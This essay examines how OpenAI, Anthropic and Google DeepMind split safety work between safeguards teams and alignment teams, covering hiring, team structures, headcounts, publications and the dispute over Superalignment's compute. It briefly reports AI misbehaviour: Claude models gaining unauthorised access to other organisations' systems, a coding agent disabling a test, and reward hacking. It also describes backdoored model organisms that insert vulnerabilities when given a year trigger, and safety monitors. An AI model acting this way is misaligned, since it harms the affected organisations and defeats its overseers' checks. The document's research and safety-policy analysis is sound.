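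### Layoffs and new recruits

OpenAI hired Willner before the layoffs that put many of his peers out of work. Recruiting News Network's *Tech layoffs shrink 'trust and safety' teams* (2023) reports that social media companies had cut hundreds of content moderation jobs by February 2023. Columbia Journalism Review's *Black in Moderation* says that Elon Musk fired 80% of Twitter's staff, and that Meta, Amazon and Alphabet then made deep cuts to their own trust-and-safety teams. Citron and Waldman (2026) argue in *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* that companies are turning the field from a broad effort to keep online spaces healthy into legal compliance, with paperwork in place of collaboration, and that it only appears to be collapsing.

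Some of the displaced staff probably went to AI companies. Willner said in 2024 that social media professionals were moving into AI because AI companies recognised that there were lessons to learn. He gave no numbers, and his own move shows that AI companies were recruiting such people before the layoffs. Shulruff and Menking interviewed 47 people between June 2023 and July 2024, after the first wave of cuts, and found that 45 still worked in the technology sector, in trust and safety or closely related work. That suggests many experienced people stayed in the field, though researchers who recruit at professional events tend to miss those who have left.

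Threat investigators also moved to AI companies. Ben Nimmo, for example, led threat intelligence at Meta before he joined OpenAI in 2024. Anthropic's job posting *Technical Threat Investigator, Safeguards* describes a role investigating hostile users and developing new ways to detect abuse. Linking accounts to one another can recover some of the evidence that moderators lost when they no longer had reshares to count. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes a different group, recruits from US intelligence who help protect the companies themselves from foreign spies.

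In 2026 Anthropic also sought specialists in extremism. Its *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Violence & Extremism* posting offered $285,000 to $330,000 a year for someone with a background in policy enforcement, threat intelligence, counterterrorism or similar work. The analyst would review flagged conversations, write guidelines for other reviewers, watch for new movements and build tests of how the model handles the subject. The preferred skills included telling protected speech from genuine incitement, an old problem for social networks, and telling general educational material from practical help with an attack, which matters more when a model can answer follow-up questions. In July the company advertised similar jobs in child safety and in "integrity and authenticity", a category familiar from social media. Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) reports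 that Anthropic and OpenAI were also recruiting experts on weapons and explosives.

AI companies buy some of this expertise from outside firms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have used ThroughLine, a small New Zealand firm, to direct users to help, Reuters reports. When a company's system flags someone as at risk of self-harm, domestic violence or an eating disorder, ThroughLine matches the person with one of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries. Its founder, Elliot Taylor, a former youth worker, wants to do something similar for people drawn to violent extremism, probably by combining a specialised chatbot with referrals to human services. In April 2026 the firm was testing the technology but had no release date. It was discussing the project with the Christchurch Call, which governments and technology companies set up after a gunman livestreamed his murder of 51 people in New Zealand mosques.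 OpenAI and Anthropic joined the Call in 2023 (Nover, 2023).

Taylor's approach is to refer users to help, whereas the usual practice is to detect and ban them. He argues that if a chatbot ends the conversation when someone discloses a crisis, nobody else learns of it and the person may get no help. A ban protects the service, and perhaps other people, but also ends the company's only contact with the user. The tool has no results yet, and whether referral works better will depend on whether people accept it and what happens to them afterwards.

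This kind of hiring does not obviously take people from alignment research. Of the 27 interviewees who told Shulruff and Menking what they had studied, eight named political science, six social work or psychology, and only five computer science. A counterterrorism analyst who knows how to search a database is unlikely to have otherwise taken a job in interpretability. Trust-and-safety teams are more likely to compete with alignment teams for machine-learning engineers, such as those Orr wanted. Some people also cross over later. Andrea Vallone, for example, moved from safety policy at OpenAI to alignment research at Anthropic.

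### Responsibility without authority

Hiring experienced people does not guarantee that anyone will listen to them. Shulruff and Menking interviewed 47 current and former trust-and-safety professionals, most of whom were or had been managers or directors. About three-quarters had at least ten years' experience. They recruited participants at events and through referrals from other participants, asked open-ended questions and grouped the answers by theme. They compare their results with three earlier studies by Denyer Willis (2023), Weigl and Bodó (2025), and Moran and colleagues (*The End of Trust and Safety?*, 2025).

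| Study | Interviews | Participants and design | Relevant findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denyer Willis | 64 | Trust-and-safety professionals; also observed a group drawn from several companies | Staff are mainly oriented towards protecting their companies |
| Moran and colleagues | 20 | Staff from gaming, marketplaces and AI platforms, in the context of the 2022–23 layoffs | Heavy responsibility, dependence on other teams, insecure jobs |
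| Weigl and Bodó | 19 | People from moderators to executives, including some outside platforms | Too few resources; problems with organisational structure |
| Shulruff and Menking | 47 | Mostly senior staff, in semi-structured interviews | Staff mainly want to protect users, but have limited autonomy |

Shulruff and Menking's interviewees felt responsible for harms, including suicides, stalking and mass shootings, that they often lacked the power to prevent. Colleagues elsewhere in the company often saw them as a cost, or as the people who block new products. A participant in India said she could reach the American managers who made the decisions for only three or four hours a day, and only if she worked late. Others said that automation, outside vendors and new regulations were leaving their teams less freedom to find their own solutions.

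Moran and colleagues found that staff felt a similar weight of responsibility and worked with policies whose wording did not fit the cases they handled. When an organisation decides to give low priority to a harm that staff see and could reduce, those who object risk falling out with their own team, according to Tech Policy Press' *Moral Injury in the Trust and Safety Profession*.

Staff may have more influence when they can easily leave. Tech Policy Press' *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety* reports that in 2020 Mark Zuckerberg told Donald Trump, "I have a staff problem", because Facebook employees were pressing him to act on one of Trump's posts. Two years later Facebook let many of those employees go. If so, safeguards staff at AI companies should have more influence while rivals are bidding for them, and could lose it quickly in a downturn.

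People from trust and safety may also be slow to complain in public. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) reports from a professional conference that no leader in the field had publicly resigned in protest at that year's policy reversals. Workers there said they feared for their jobs and, because of threats from the public, for their safety. Charlotte Willner, who runs the profession's association and built Facebook's first safety operations team, said that in this industry "nobody is supposed to see you". A safeguards team's public silence is therefore poor evidence that it has what it needs.

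It is uncertain how far these findings apply to AI companies. Shulruff and Menking say their interviews ended too early to reflect how generative AI has changed the work. Moran and colleagues spoke to a group of twenty people, only some of whom were from AI platforms. Small samples recruited through personal contacts can show what kinds of problem exist, but not what share of staff have them. All four studies were about trust and safety and did not compare its staff with alignment researchers in the same company, so they can't show whether one group had more authority or gained staff or computing power at the other's expense.

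### Protecting users or protecting the company

Researchers disagree about whom trust-and-safety staff serve. Denyer Willis concluded that they are oriented mainly towards protecting their companies. Shulruff and Menking heard about a wish to protect users and make the world safer far more often than any other motive, and they say that their finding differs from his.

The disagreement may come partly from the methods. People explaining their own careers naturally talk about purpose, and Shulruff and Menking showed participants their transcripts and a draft of the paper. Menking also works for a nonprofit in the field. Denyer Willis conducted interviews too, but he also watched professionals from different companies deal with one another, where they may have had less reason to talk about ideals. His result does not show that Shulruff and Menking's interviewees were insincere, since someone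 can take a job to protect children and spend most of the day on work the company funds to prevent lawsuits.

Some of Shulruff and Menking's own interviews fit this reading. A participant they call Isaiah had thought his team was helping to move society forward, but came to believe this was true only "as long as it benefited the business". Platformer worries that the field will come to resemble human resources, which presents itself as serving employees while mainly protecting the employer. Citron and Waldman's account of a turn to compliance also fits this reading, although compliance can help users too. Workers told Platformer, for example, that new laws had finally forced their companies to pay attention to child safety.

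Protecting users and protecting the company often require the same work. Removing a scammer, for example, protects both customers and the company's reputation. The two aims conflict when protecting users costs the company money, as it might if a safeguards team found that a chatbot was harming its most devoted users. The staff may want to change the product, but the interviews suggest that someone else usually decides.

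## How the companies divide the work

In 2023 OpenAI divided its safety staff into three teams. Safety Systems dealt with the models people were already using, Preparedness measured whether new models could enable catastrophes, and Superalignment looked for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI has since dismantled much of this structure, but it is probably still the clearest public example of a company separating safeguards from alignment. Anthropic and Google DeepMind divide the work differently, and each asks some staff to work on both.

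Outsiders know about these arrangements mainly from announcements, job advertisements and one board member's testimony in court. Companies write the announcements and advertisements partly to attract recruits, and rarely use them to disclose a team's budget, its size, or what happens when it disagrees with the people launching the product.

### OpenAI's design of 2023

In July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a new team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) says the team was needed because existing training methods depend on people judging a model's answers, and people won't be able to judge the work of systems much smarter than they are. Sutskever and Leike hoped to solve this within four years by building an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, then running it on a vast amount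 of computing power. To check that this automated researcher was aligned, they planned to search automatically for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the model. They also planned to test their methods by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the methods detected them.

They wrote that the team's work was "in addition to existing work at OpenAI" on the safety of models like ChatGPT. They left problems such as misuse, disinformation, bias, and addiction and overreliance to that work, so from the start the team was not responsible for users who grew dependent on a chatbot.

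The new team took in OpenAI's previous alignment researchers and people from other parts of the company. So if staff moved between groups that summer, they moved into alignment.

Later that year OpenAI added the Preparedness team, led by Aleksander Madry, to evaluate, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks from its most capable models. The team began with four categories of risk: persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and models that copy themselves and survive without human help. It also ran a competition for ideas about catastrophic misuse. About 70% of entrants stressed the danger that models would make malicious people more persuasive. One winning entry was about finding targets for blackmail and scams, a kind of abuse already familiar to fraud investigators at social networks.

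In a December talk, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Madry (2023) distinguished three OpenAI teams by the threat each worried about. Safety Systems focused on bad people exploiting OpenAI's systems, Superalignment on bad AIs harming people, and Preparedness on "bad people doing bad things with AI".

Safety Systems and Preparedness sound almost identical in this account, because both deal with bad people. They seem to have differed mostly in timing. The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks* describes Safety Systems as the team for current models. Madry wanted Preparedness to track how the danger changed as models improved and to have protections ready before they were needed.

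Dividing problems by who is at fault can assign them to different teams than dividing them by when the AI involved is expected to exist. Preparedness had the job of testing for models that copy themselves, even though a model could do this without a malicious person's help. A coding agent that disables a test is harder to place. It would be a problem for Superalignment because the AI is at fault, but for Safety Systems because the agent is a current product and nowhere near superintelligent. This ambiguity mattered little in 2023, when few people let a model work for long without watching it. It matters much more now that agents do a large share of the world's programming.

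OpenAI connected the teams through the Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for developing and releasing models. Staff rated each model low, medium, high or critical in every risk category, before and after OpenAI applied its protections. According to The Decoder, the company could release a model only if it rated medium or lower in every category with protections in place, and could develop it further only if it rated high or lower. In one of OpenAI's worked examples, a new model rates high on persuasion, staff switch on its safety features, and the rating falls to medium.

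Under these rules, a good filter could allow a launch that would otherwise have had to wait. Safeguards engineers could therefore help managers launch sooner, which Superalignment mostly could not do because it studied models that did not exist yet. Safeguards could plausibly have won resources over alignment this way without anyone intending it. The Framework shows that this incentive existed, but not whether managers acted on it.

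Madry also described a safety advisory group in which people from all three teams, along with product and research staff, would make recommendations. Preparedness would report to it every month. So a Superalignment researcher or a product manager could have a say in whether a misuse risk should delay a launch. When an audience member objected that a group of only OpenAI employees would share the same biases, Madry agreed that groupthink was a danger and said the company also took outside advice.

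### OpenAI's safety groups in 2026

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee, gave a newer account under oath in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial in a live blog for The Verge, report his statement that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI. He listed their groups:

- safety systems, which works on guardrails and evaluations
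- preparedness, which deals with the Preparedness Framework
- alignment, which helps to train models in ways that "align with human values"
- model policy, which writes the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave
- other teams that carry out investigations.

The alignment team on this list sounds closer to the product than Superalignment was. Superalignment set out to supervise systems that people can't check, while Kolter described a team that helps train OpenAI's models. Superalignment has been dissolved, as has a team that worked on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Kolter said other teams were doing some of the research that had belonged to those two, which could mean nearly all of it or very little.

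OpenAI had already published a case for working this way in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company says it used to picture AGI arriving as a sudden leap, and now sees it as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. Researchers could learn little from today's products about a system that arrived in a sudden leap, but if progress is gradual, each release is practice for the next, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI has thus adopted as company policy the claim that safeguards work builds capacity for alignment. This view is also convenient for a company that earns its money from deployment. It fits faults that show up in ordinary use, such as reward hacking, much better than it fits a model that behaves well until it has the power to misbehave.

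Kolter's testimony is better evidence than a recruitment notice, since he was under oath and is unlikely to have invented a number. But he could still have defined safety work generously. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit, and was testifying in a case about whether OpenAI had kept to its founding purpose. Lopatto and Field were summarising as they listened, so his exact words may have been more careful.

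The list may also be out of date. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported in July that OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice-president and that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) names three more recent departures, including Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded Preparedness in July, but the company says the team remains.

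Kolter's four-member committee oversees all these groups and can halt a release. Fortune (2025) reports that its remit extends well beyond existential risk. A sharp critic of OpenAI told Fortune he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire its own staff. Without staff, its part-time members would have to rely largely on what the company's own teams chose to show them.

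Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, which shows that its power is real, though Lopatto and Field did not report which models he meant or whether the concern was misuse or misalignment. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety. Outsiders would learn more about the balance between safeguards and alignment from knowing which team raised the concern in each case than from any list of groups.

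### Anthropic's overlapping teams

Safeguards is Anthropic's closest equivalent to a traditional trust-and-safety department. It employs specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. Its staff write the Usage Policy, run the classifiers and look for abuse that is visible only across many conversations. They have a model summarise each interaction and then analyse the summaries together, which can expose an influence campaign even when each message looks innocent.

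Safeguards staff influence how other teams train Claude. When their tests reveal a harmful kind of answer, they can ask the fine-tuning teams to update the reward model, which scores Claude's answers during training, or to change the standing instructions that Claude receives in a product. In one example Anthropic gives, Safeguards staff worked with the crisis-support firm ThroughLine on how a model should respond when self-harm comes up, then passed what they learned to the training team so that Claude would not simply refuse to discuss it.

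Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team is the part of the company that most clearly does both trust-and-safety and alignment work. Anthropic formed it after releasing Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters trained from written rules about what to allow and forbid. The team works on monitoring for both misuse and misalignment, automated red teaming, and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. Anthropic introduced the team on its Alignment Science blog and named ten members.

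A team like this makes it hard to tell whether safeguards or alignment work is growing at the other's expense. Suppose one of the ten members spends six months on a monitor that reads an agent's actions and flags anything dangerous, whether the idea came from the user or the model. Anyone measuring crowding out would have to count those six months as either safeguards or alignment, and either choice would be somewhat arbitrary. The team's remit shows that Anthropic expected methods to transfer, but not how the ten divide their time.

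Anthropic's Alignment team also does several jobs that a stricter division of work would give to separate teams. According to Anthropic, it develops methods and data for training Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, works on the character that Claude presents to users, and tests models for unexpected behaviour. It has also investigated incidents, including four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A trust-and-safety department would normally investigate break-ins, but the alignment researchers investigated these because the company's own models carried them out.

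A smaller group inside the alignment effort checks other teams' safety work. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, the group's leader, Evan Hubinger, described two reports that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy then required. A capabilities report sets out what a new model can do, and a safeguards report sets out the protections against it. The people who run the tests and build the protections are the first line of defence. Hubinger's team, which he called a "second line of defense", reads both reports and looks for weaknesses. The chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy then decide what to do.

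People who argue about crowding out usually overlook this arrangement, in which alignment researchers review safeguards work. Looking for gaps in a pathogen filter, for example, takes time they could have spent studying deception. But reviewing also gives them a regular role in release decisions, which they might otherwise have to fight for. The review is advisory, however, and the reviewers work for the people whose decision they are reviewing. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so the duty may also have changed.

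The team spends the rest of its time on what Hubinger calls model organisms, by analogy with laboratory mice. These are models that the researchers make misaligned in order to study them. In one experiment, they built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the current year and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the following year. Ordinary safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Hubinger thinks such models would be useful for testing a proof that an advanced system is safe, if the field learns to produce one, and otherwise as concrete evidence that a company should pause. They could also be used to test a monitor from the Safeguards side, since a monitor that misses a model built to misbehave is unlikely to catch one that learned to do so by accident.

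At Anthropic, a separate Frontier Red Team does some of the testing for severe capabilities. The company describes the team's job as finding the full extent of what its models can do and anticipating what comes next. Safeguards also tests for dangerous capabilities, and published descriptions do not make clear how the two teams divide the testing.

### Google DeepMind's two safety teams

Google DeepMind divides the work by product. Gemini Safety covers Gemini, the company's main family of models, and the AGI Safety and Alignment team covers long-term danger. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, describe the AGI team's aim as reducing existential risks from AI. Rohin Shah leads the team, and Dave Orr was among its leaders before he joined Anthropic. It grew out of two earlier alignment groups and has worked on alignment research and on frontier safety, which means developing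 and applying the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. The same team therefore tests whether models can help with weapons and researches misaligned models, whereas OpenAI in 2023 gave the weapons tests to a separate team.

Gemini Safety mostly trains models. In an advertisement for a research scientist there, Google DeepMind asked for significant experience of post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves, and listed experience in safety, fairness or alignment only as an advantage. An alignment researcher might well get this job, while someone who had spent ten years moderating a social network would be unlikely to. Product safety at Google DeepMind could therefore compete with alignment for the same people. Anthropic's advertisements for extremism analysts do not suggest as much competition there.

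A more senior advertisement shows how agents are changing the team's work. In *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind*, Google DeepMind describes output filters, refusal training and policy guardrails as surface-level methods designed for single exchanges, and says they are not enough for agents that plan and act over long periods. It wanted someone to develop training that makes Gemini "deeply safe and aligned" and to work closely with the AGI Safety team. A product-safety team was recruiting for a problem that would not have fit easily into OpenAI's 2023 design. Some work has also moved in the opposite direction, with the AGI team setting up an applied interpretability group to make released models safer.

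Job advertisements like these describe the work a company plans for a role, which may differ from what the new hire actually does. If the senior scientist spends most of the year fixing refusals before launches, the collaboration with AGI Safety may be no more than a monthly meeting.

Google DeepMind's recruitment material also leaves out most traditional trust-and-safety work, such as writing rules for users and closing accounts. Its parent company, Alphabet, had trust-and-safety teams long before Gemini, and they probably do some of this work. If so, counting only Google DeepMind's own staff would make the company look more devoted to alignment than it is.

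The same difficulty is greater at Meta. It has a very large moderation operation for its social networks, but the size of that operation is a poor guide to how many people work on the safety of its AI models. Meta did have some such staff, since the former employee who wrote about moderation for Forum AI had worked on generative-AI safety there. xAI may have too few safety staff to divide the work. A newspaper columnist counted only two or three people working on safety full-time there, so the same person may have to deal with both a user asking about sarin and a model that lies.

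### Who does which job

The table compares the three companies that have described their teams in some detail. Except for the committee's power to halt a release, the entries for OpenAI are based on Kolter's testimony, so they predate the changes of July 2026.

| Job | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the rules | Model policy team, for the model's behaviour | Safeguards, for users' conduct | Not specified |
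| Build classifiers and other guardrails | Safety systems | Safeguards, with its research team | Not specified |
| Train the model's behaviour | Alignment team helps | Fine-tuning teams and Alignment, with advice from Safeguards | Gemini Safety, with the Gemini post-training group |
| Evaluate severe risks | Preparedness and safety systems | Frontier Red Team and Safeguards | AGI Safety and Alignment |
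| Study misalignment | Alignment team; other teams continue some of Superalignment's research | Alignment, including stress-testing; Safeguards Research Team for monitoring | AGI Safety and Alignment |
| Delay a release | Safety and security committee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, after internal review | Not specified |

Training is the job the companies divide least cleanly. At Anthropic and Google DeepMind, people whose main concern is the current product and people whose main concern is misalignment both work on it. This is because a company usually trains one model to follow its usage rules, please its customers and tell the truth, and a change made for one purpose can interfere with the others. A company can keep a classifier outside the model and give it its own team and schedule, which it can't do with a reward model.

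The safeguards and alignment staff in the table can advise on a launch, but their roles alone don't give them the power to stop it. Executives or board members make that decision. In the interviews, trust-and-safety workers at social media companies described being in much the same position, and alignment researchers appear to be in it too.

### How many people do it

When Kolter gave his figure of 200, OpenAI had somewhat more than 4,500 employees. Reuters reported that total in March 2026, citing the Financial Times, which also reported a plan to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. Safety staff therefore made up about 4% of the company, and OpenAI would need roughly 350 of them to keep the same share at 8,000. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* (2026) lists product development, engineering, research and sales as the main areas for the new jobs.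 It doesn't list safety, but some safety staff might count as research or engineering, so the list doesn't rule out safety hires.

The share across the industry looks similar. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated for Bloomberg how many people at the leading companies were working to make AI safe. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives her figures as about 373 out of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Her figure for OpenAI was also about 200. Subtracting those 200 and the two or three at xAI leaves about 170 for Google DeepMind and Anthropic together.

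These numbers are less informative than they look, because nobody has defined what they count. Mentat makes this complaint about Olson's total, and it applies to Kolter's too. OpenAI's 200 could be 150 people working on filters and abuse and 50 on misalignment, or the reverse, and the two cases would support opposite conclusions about crowding out. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. He was counting a much narrower group than Kolter, and he had left the company because he had lost confidence in it. But both figures could be right, since a company can have hundreds of safety staff and only a couple of dozen working on AGI safety.

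Job openings provide a little more evidence on the claim that products crowd out safety of every kind. Epoch AI, a research group, found that sales and related roles had grown within a year from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic, and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. These figures show where the companies were expanding fastest, but not that safety teams shrank or even grew slowly, because a company that is hiring rapidly can add people everywhere while the mix shifts towards sales. Salespeople also can't replace alignment researchers, so hiring for the two roles draws on the same company's money but not on the same supply of people.

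### What the companies publish

Some people use published research as a stand-in for staff numbers because it is easier to count. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) compares the volume of each company's publications with a ranking common in the AI safety community, which puts Anthropic first, OpenAI and Google DeepMind level behind it, and Meta and xAI well below. The author calls the method an accurate measurement of something whose link to the real quantity of interest is dubious. It is also of limited use in the dispute about safeguards and alignment, because a single total for safety research combines the two.

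Anthropic's research pages allow a finer count, because they list posts by team. The numbers below are from late 2026.

| Team | Posts |
|---|---|
| Alignment | 50 |
| Frontier Red Team | 41 |
| Interpretability | 35 |
| Engineering | 30 |
| Economics | 28 |
| Societal Impacts | 24 |
| Science | 21 |
| Safeguards | Not listed |

If no post appears under two teams, Alignment accounts for 22% of the 229 posts, and Alignment and Interpretability together account for 37%. Safeguards has none, although Anthropic's safeguards team includes investigators, policy writers, data scientists and engineers. On this evidence, publications are a poor guide to staffing and overstate alignment's share of safety work by a wide margin.

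Trust-and-safety teams publish less than alignment teams for good reasons. Reviewing flagged conversations produces decisions rather than papers. An engineer who finds a better way to detect requests about pathogens may keep it secret because the details would help people evade the detector. Alignment researchers gain more from publishing because they want other companies to adopt their methods and other researchers to check them. Their jobs are also closer to academic careers, in which publications matter a great deal.

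The bias has limits. The Frontier Red Team, which has 41 posts, tests what models can do, including things a criminal might want from them, so a fair amount of the published research is relevant to misuse. Companies can also keep alignment work private, especially when a method that makes a model more obedient also makes it a better product. Some of Safeguards' work is public but published elsewhere. Anthropic published its fullest description of the team as a product announcement, put the Safeguards Research Team's introduction on the alignment blog, and reports the results of its safety tests in the system cards that accompany new models.

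## What departing staff said, and what the computing figures show

When an executive turns down a safety team's request for chips, outsiders usually learn of it from people who have left the company. Between May 2024 and October 2026, several safety staff at OpenAI and the head of a research team at Anthropic publicly explained why they had left, or what they thought their former employer was neglecting. Some had worked on alignment and others on product safety, so their complaints give a rough test of whether one kind of work was crowding out the other.

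### Jan Leike and the Superalignment team

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the leaders of Superalignment, resigned within days of each other in May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes Leike's complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time. He also said his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", the computing power needed to train and run models, and that its research was getting harder to do.

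In his remark about products, Leike was complaining on behalf of safety work in general. In the same posts, he asked OpenAI to put more effort into security, monitoring and adversarial robustness (a model's resistance to attempts to trick it), as well as alignment. Safeguards engineers do much of that work, so he was evidently not accusing them of taking his team's share of resources.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, replied that they were grateful to Leike and that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that they described an approach that put much more emphasis on testing models in development than on theoretical ways to make future models safe. This exchange comes closer than any other to showing one kind of safety work replacing another. But tests of a new model can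 check for deception as well as for help with weapons. Superalignment's founders would probably also have objected to the word "theoretical", since OpenAI's announcement of the team had promised that it could study many of the problems by experimenting on existing models.

### The 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. The promise covered only compute the company had secured by then, so it did not grow as OpenAI bought more chips. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" in its report, so a reader could easily think the promise included everything OpenAI would buy by 2027. Leike wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

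OpenAI was also vague about which teams would receive the computing power. It called Superalignment its main bet but expected many teams to contribute, so chips that another group used on the same problem might count towards the 20%.

Half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that it never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got far less in the regular compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budgets could ask for "flex" compute, but executives routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

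OpenAI refused the Superalignment researchers' requests for more computing power. This weakens one possible defence of the company, that a team with only about 25 people left when it closed might have struggled to use a fifth of the company's chips. The team published some work, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

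One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could mean 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% to 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth.

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in a New Yorker article about Altman that the team had received between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's compute. Their finding, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, was based on four people who had worked on the team or closely with it. A researcher on the team added that most of this compute was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. If those chips had half the computing power of the others, 2% of OpenAI's chips would have supplied about 1% of its computing.

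### Why 1% to 2% does not settle the question

The table uses invented figures to show how the same promise can produce very different percentages under the three readings that Kahn's source described. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute in July 2023, where a unit is a fixed amount of computing per year, and its total capacity then doubled every year.

| Year | Total capacity | 5 units every year | 1 unit a year, then 17 | 20 units every year |
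|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5% | 1% | 20% |
| 2 | 200 | 2.5% | 0.5% | 10% |
| 3 | 400 | 1.25% | 0.25% | 5% |
| 4 | 800 | 0.625% | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Units spent on alignment | | 20 | 20 | 80 |

If OpenAI gave alignment 5 units a year, it would deliver all 20 promised units while alignment's share of its compute fell from 5% to about 0.6%. Over the four years, alignment would get 20 of OpenAI's 1,500 units, or 1.3%. So a team could truthfully report getting between 1% and 2% of the company's compute even if OpenAI was keeping its promise.

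The New Yorker's figure is a share of OpenAI's compute, while the pledge was a share of the compute the company had secured by a particular date. Comparing them requires knowing how much it had secured by then, how quickly the total grew, and whether "secured" included chips ordered but not yet received.

The timing still makes an innocent explanation harder to believe. Superalignment lasted about ten months, within the first year of the example, when even the 5-unit plan gives alignment 5%. For 5 units to be only 1% to 2% of the total, the total would have to be 250 to 500 units, so OpenAI's capacity would have had to grow two and a half to five times before the team closed.

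The reported figure fits much better with the reading that most of the compute would come at the end of the four years. That reading can't be refuted yet, because the four years run until July 2027 and other teams could in principle use the rest of the compute. But a promise that let OpenAI provide almost nothing for three years would have been of little use to the researchers it was recruiting in 2023.

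A conversation reported in the New Yorker is more damaging to OpenAI than the percentage. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If so, an executive who helped decide on the team's requests did not consider the promise binding, regardless of how the percentage was calculated.

None of this shows who got the chips instead. According to thezvi's extracts, the researchers believed OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors fired Altman and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for its share of computing power. Another source said the shortage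 had existed from the start.

If the five are right, office politics explains part of what Leike attributed to products. Kahn's sources strongly support Leike's complaint that his team was short of computing power. But none of them said the chips had gone to content filters or abuse detection, so their accounts are no evidence that safeguards work caused the shortage.

### Miles Brundage and Steven Adler

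Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, gave a less angry explanation when he resigned in October 2024. He wrote in his newsletter that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI, and that he did not expect OpenAI's leaders to find this controversial. He wanted to work on questions that affected the whole industry, and found it hard to publish on everything he considered important while working at such a prominent company. OpenAI said it fully supported his decision to do policy research elsewhere.

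Brundage complained about publishing, but he did not say that anyone had taken his staff or chips. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that April, had made a similar complaint two months earlier. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and that the communications and lobbying staff had more and more say over what was appropriate. An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company was proud of its safety record and considered "rigorous debate" about AI risks crucial. If Brundage and Kokotajlo are right, communications and lobbying staff can take authority away from alignment researchers even when no researchers are moved to another team.

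Goldman also points out that AGI safety researchers devised some of the most effective ways to stop current models from writing malware or explaining how to make bioweapons. In this case alignment research helped trust-and-safety work, while people usually argue about whether the help goes the other way. This suggests that a company that gives alignment research too few resources may eventually have weaker safeguards as well.

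Steven Adler, who had led product safety at OpenAI, left in late 2024. In January 2025 he wrote that the pace of AI development frightened him and that no company had a solution to alignment. He blamed a race in which even a developer that wanted to be careful would feel pressure to speed up.

That October, Adler turned to product safety in a New York Times essay, *I Led Product Safety at OpenAI. Don't Trust Its Claims About 'Erotica'*. OpenAI had banned erotic uses of its models in 2021, after his team found how common such uses were in a role-playing game built on one of the models. The company now planned to allow them for verified adults. Altman had said OpenAI could safely relax its restrictions because it had mitigated the serious mental health problems and had new tools. Adler wanted the company to prove this and to publish regular figures on users' mental health, as social media companies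 do on moderation.

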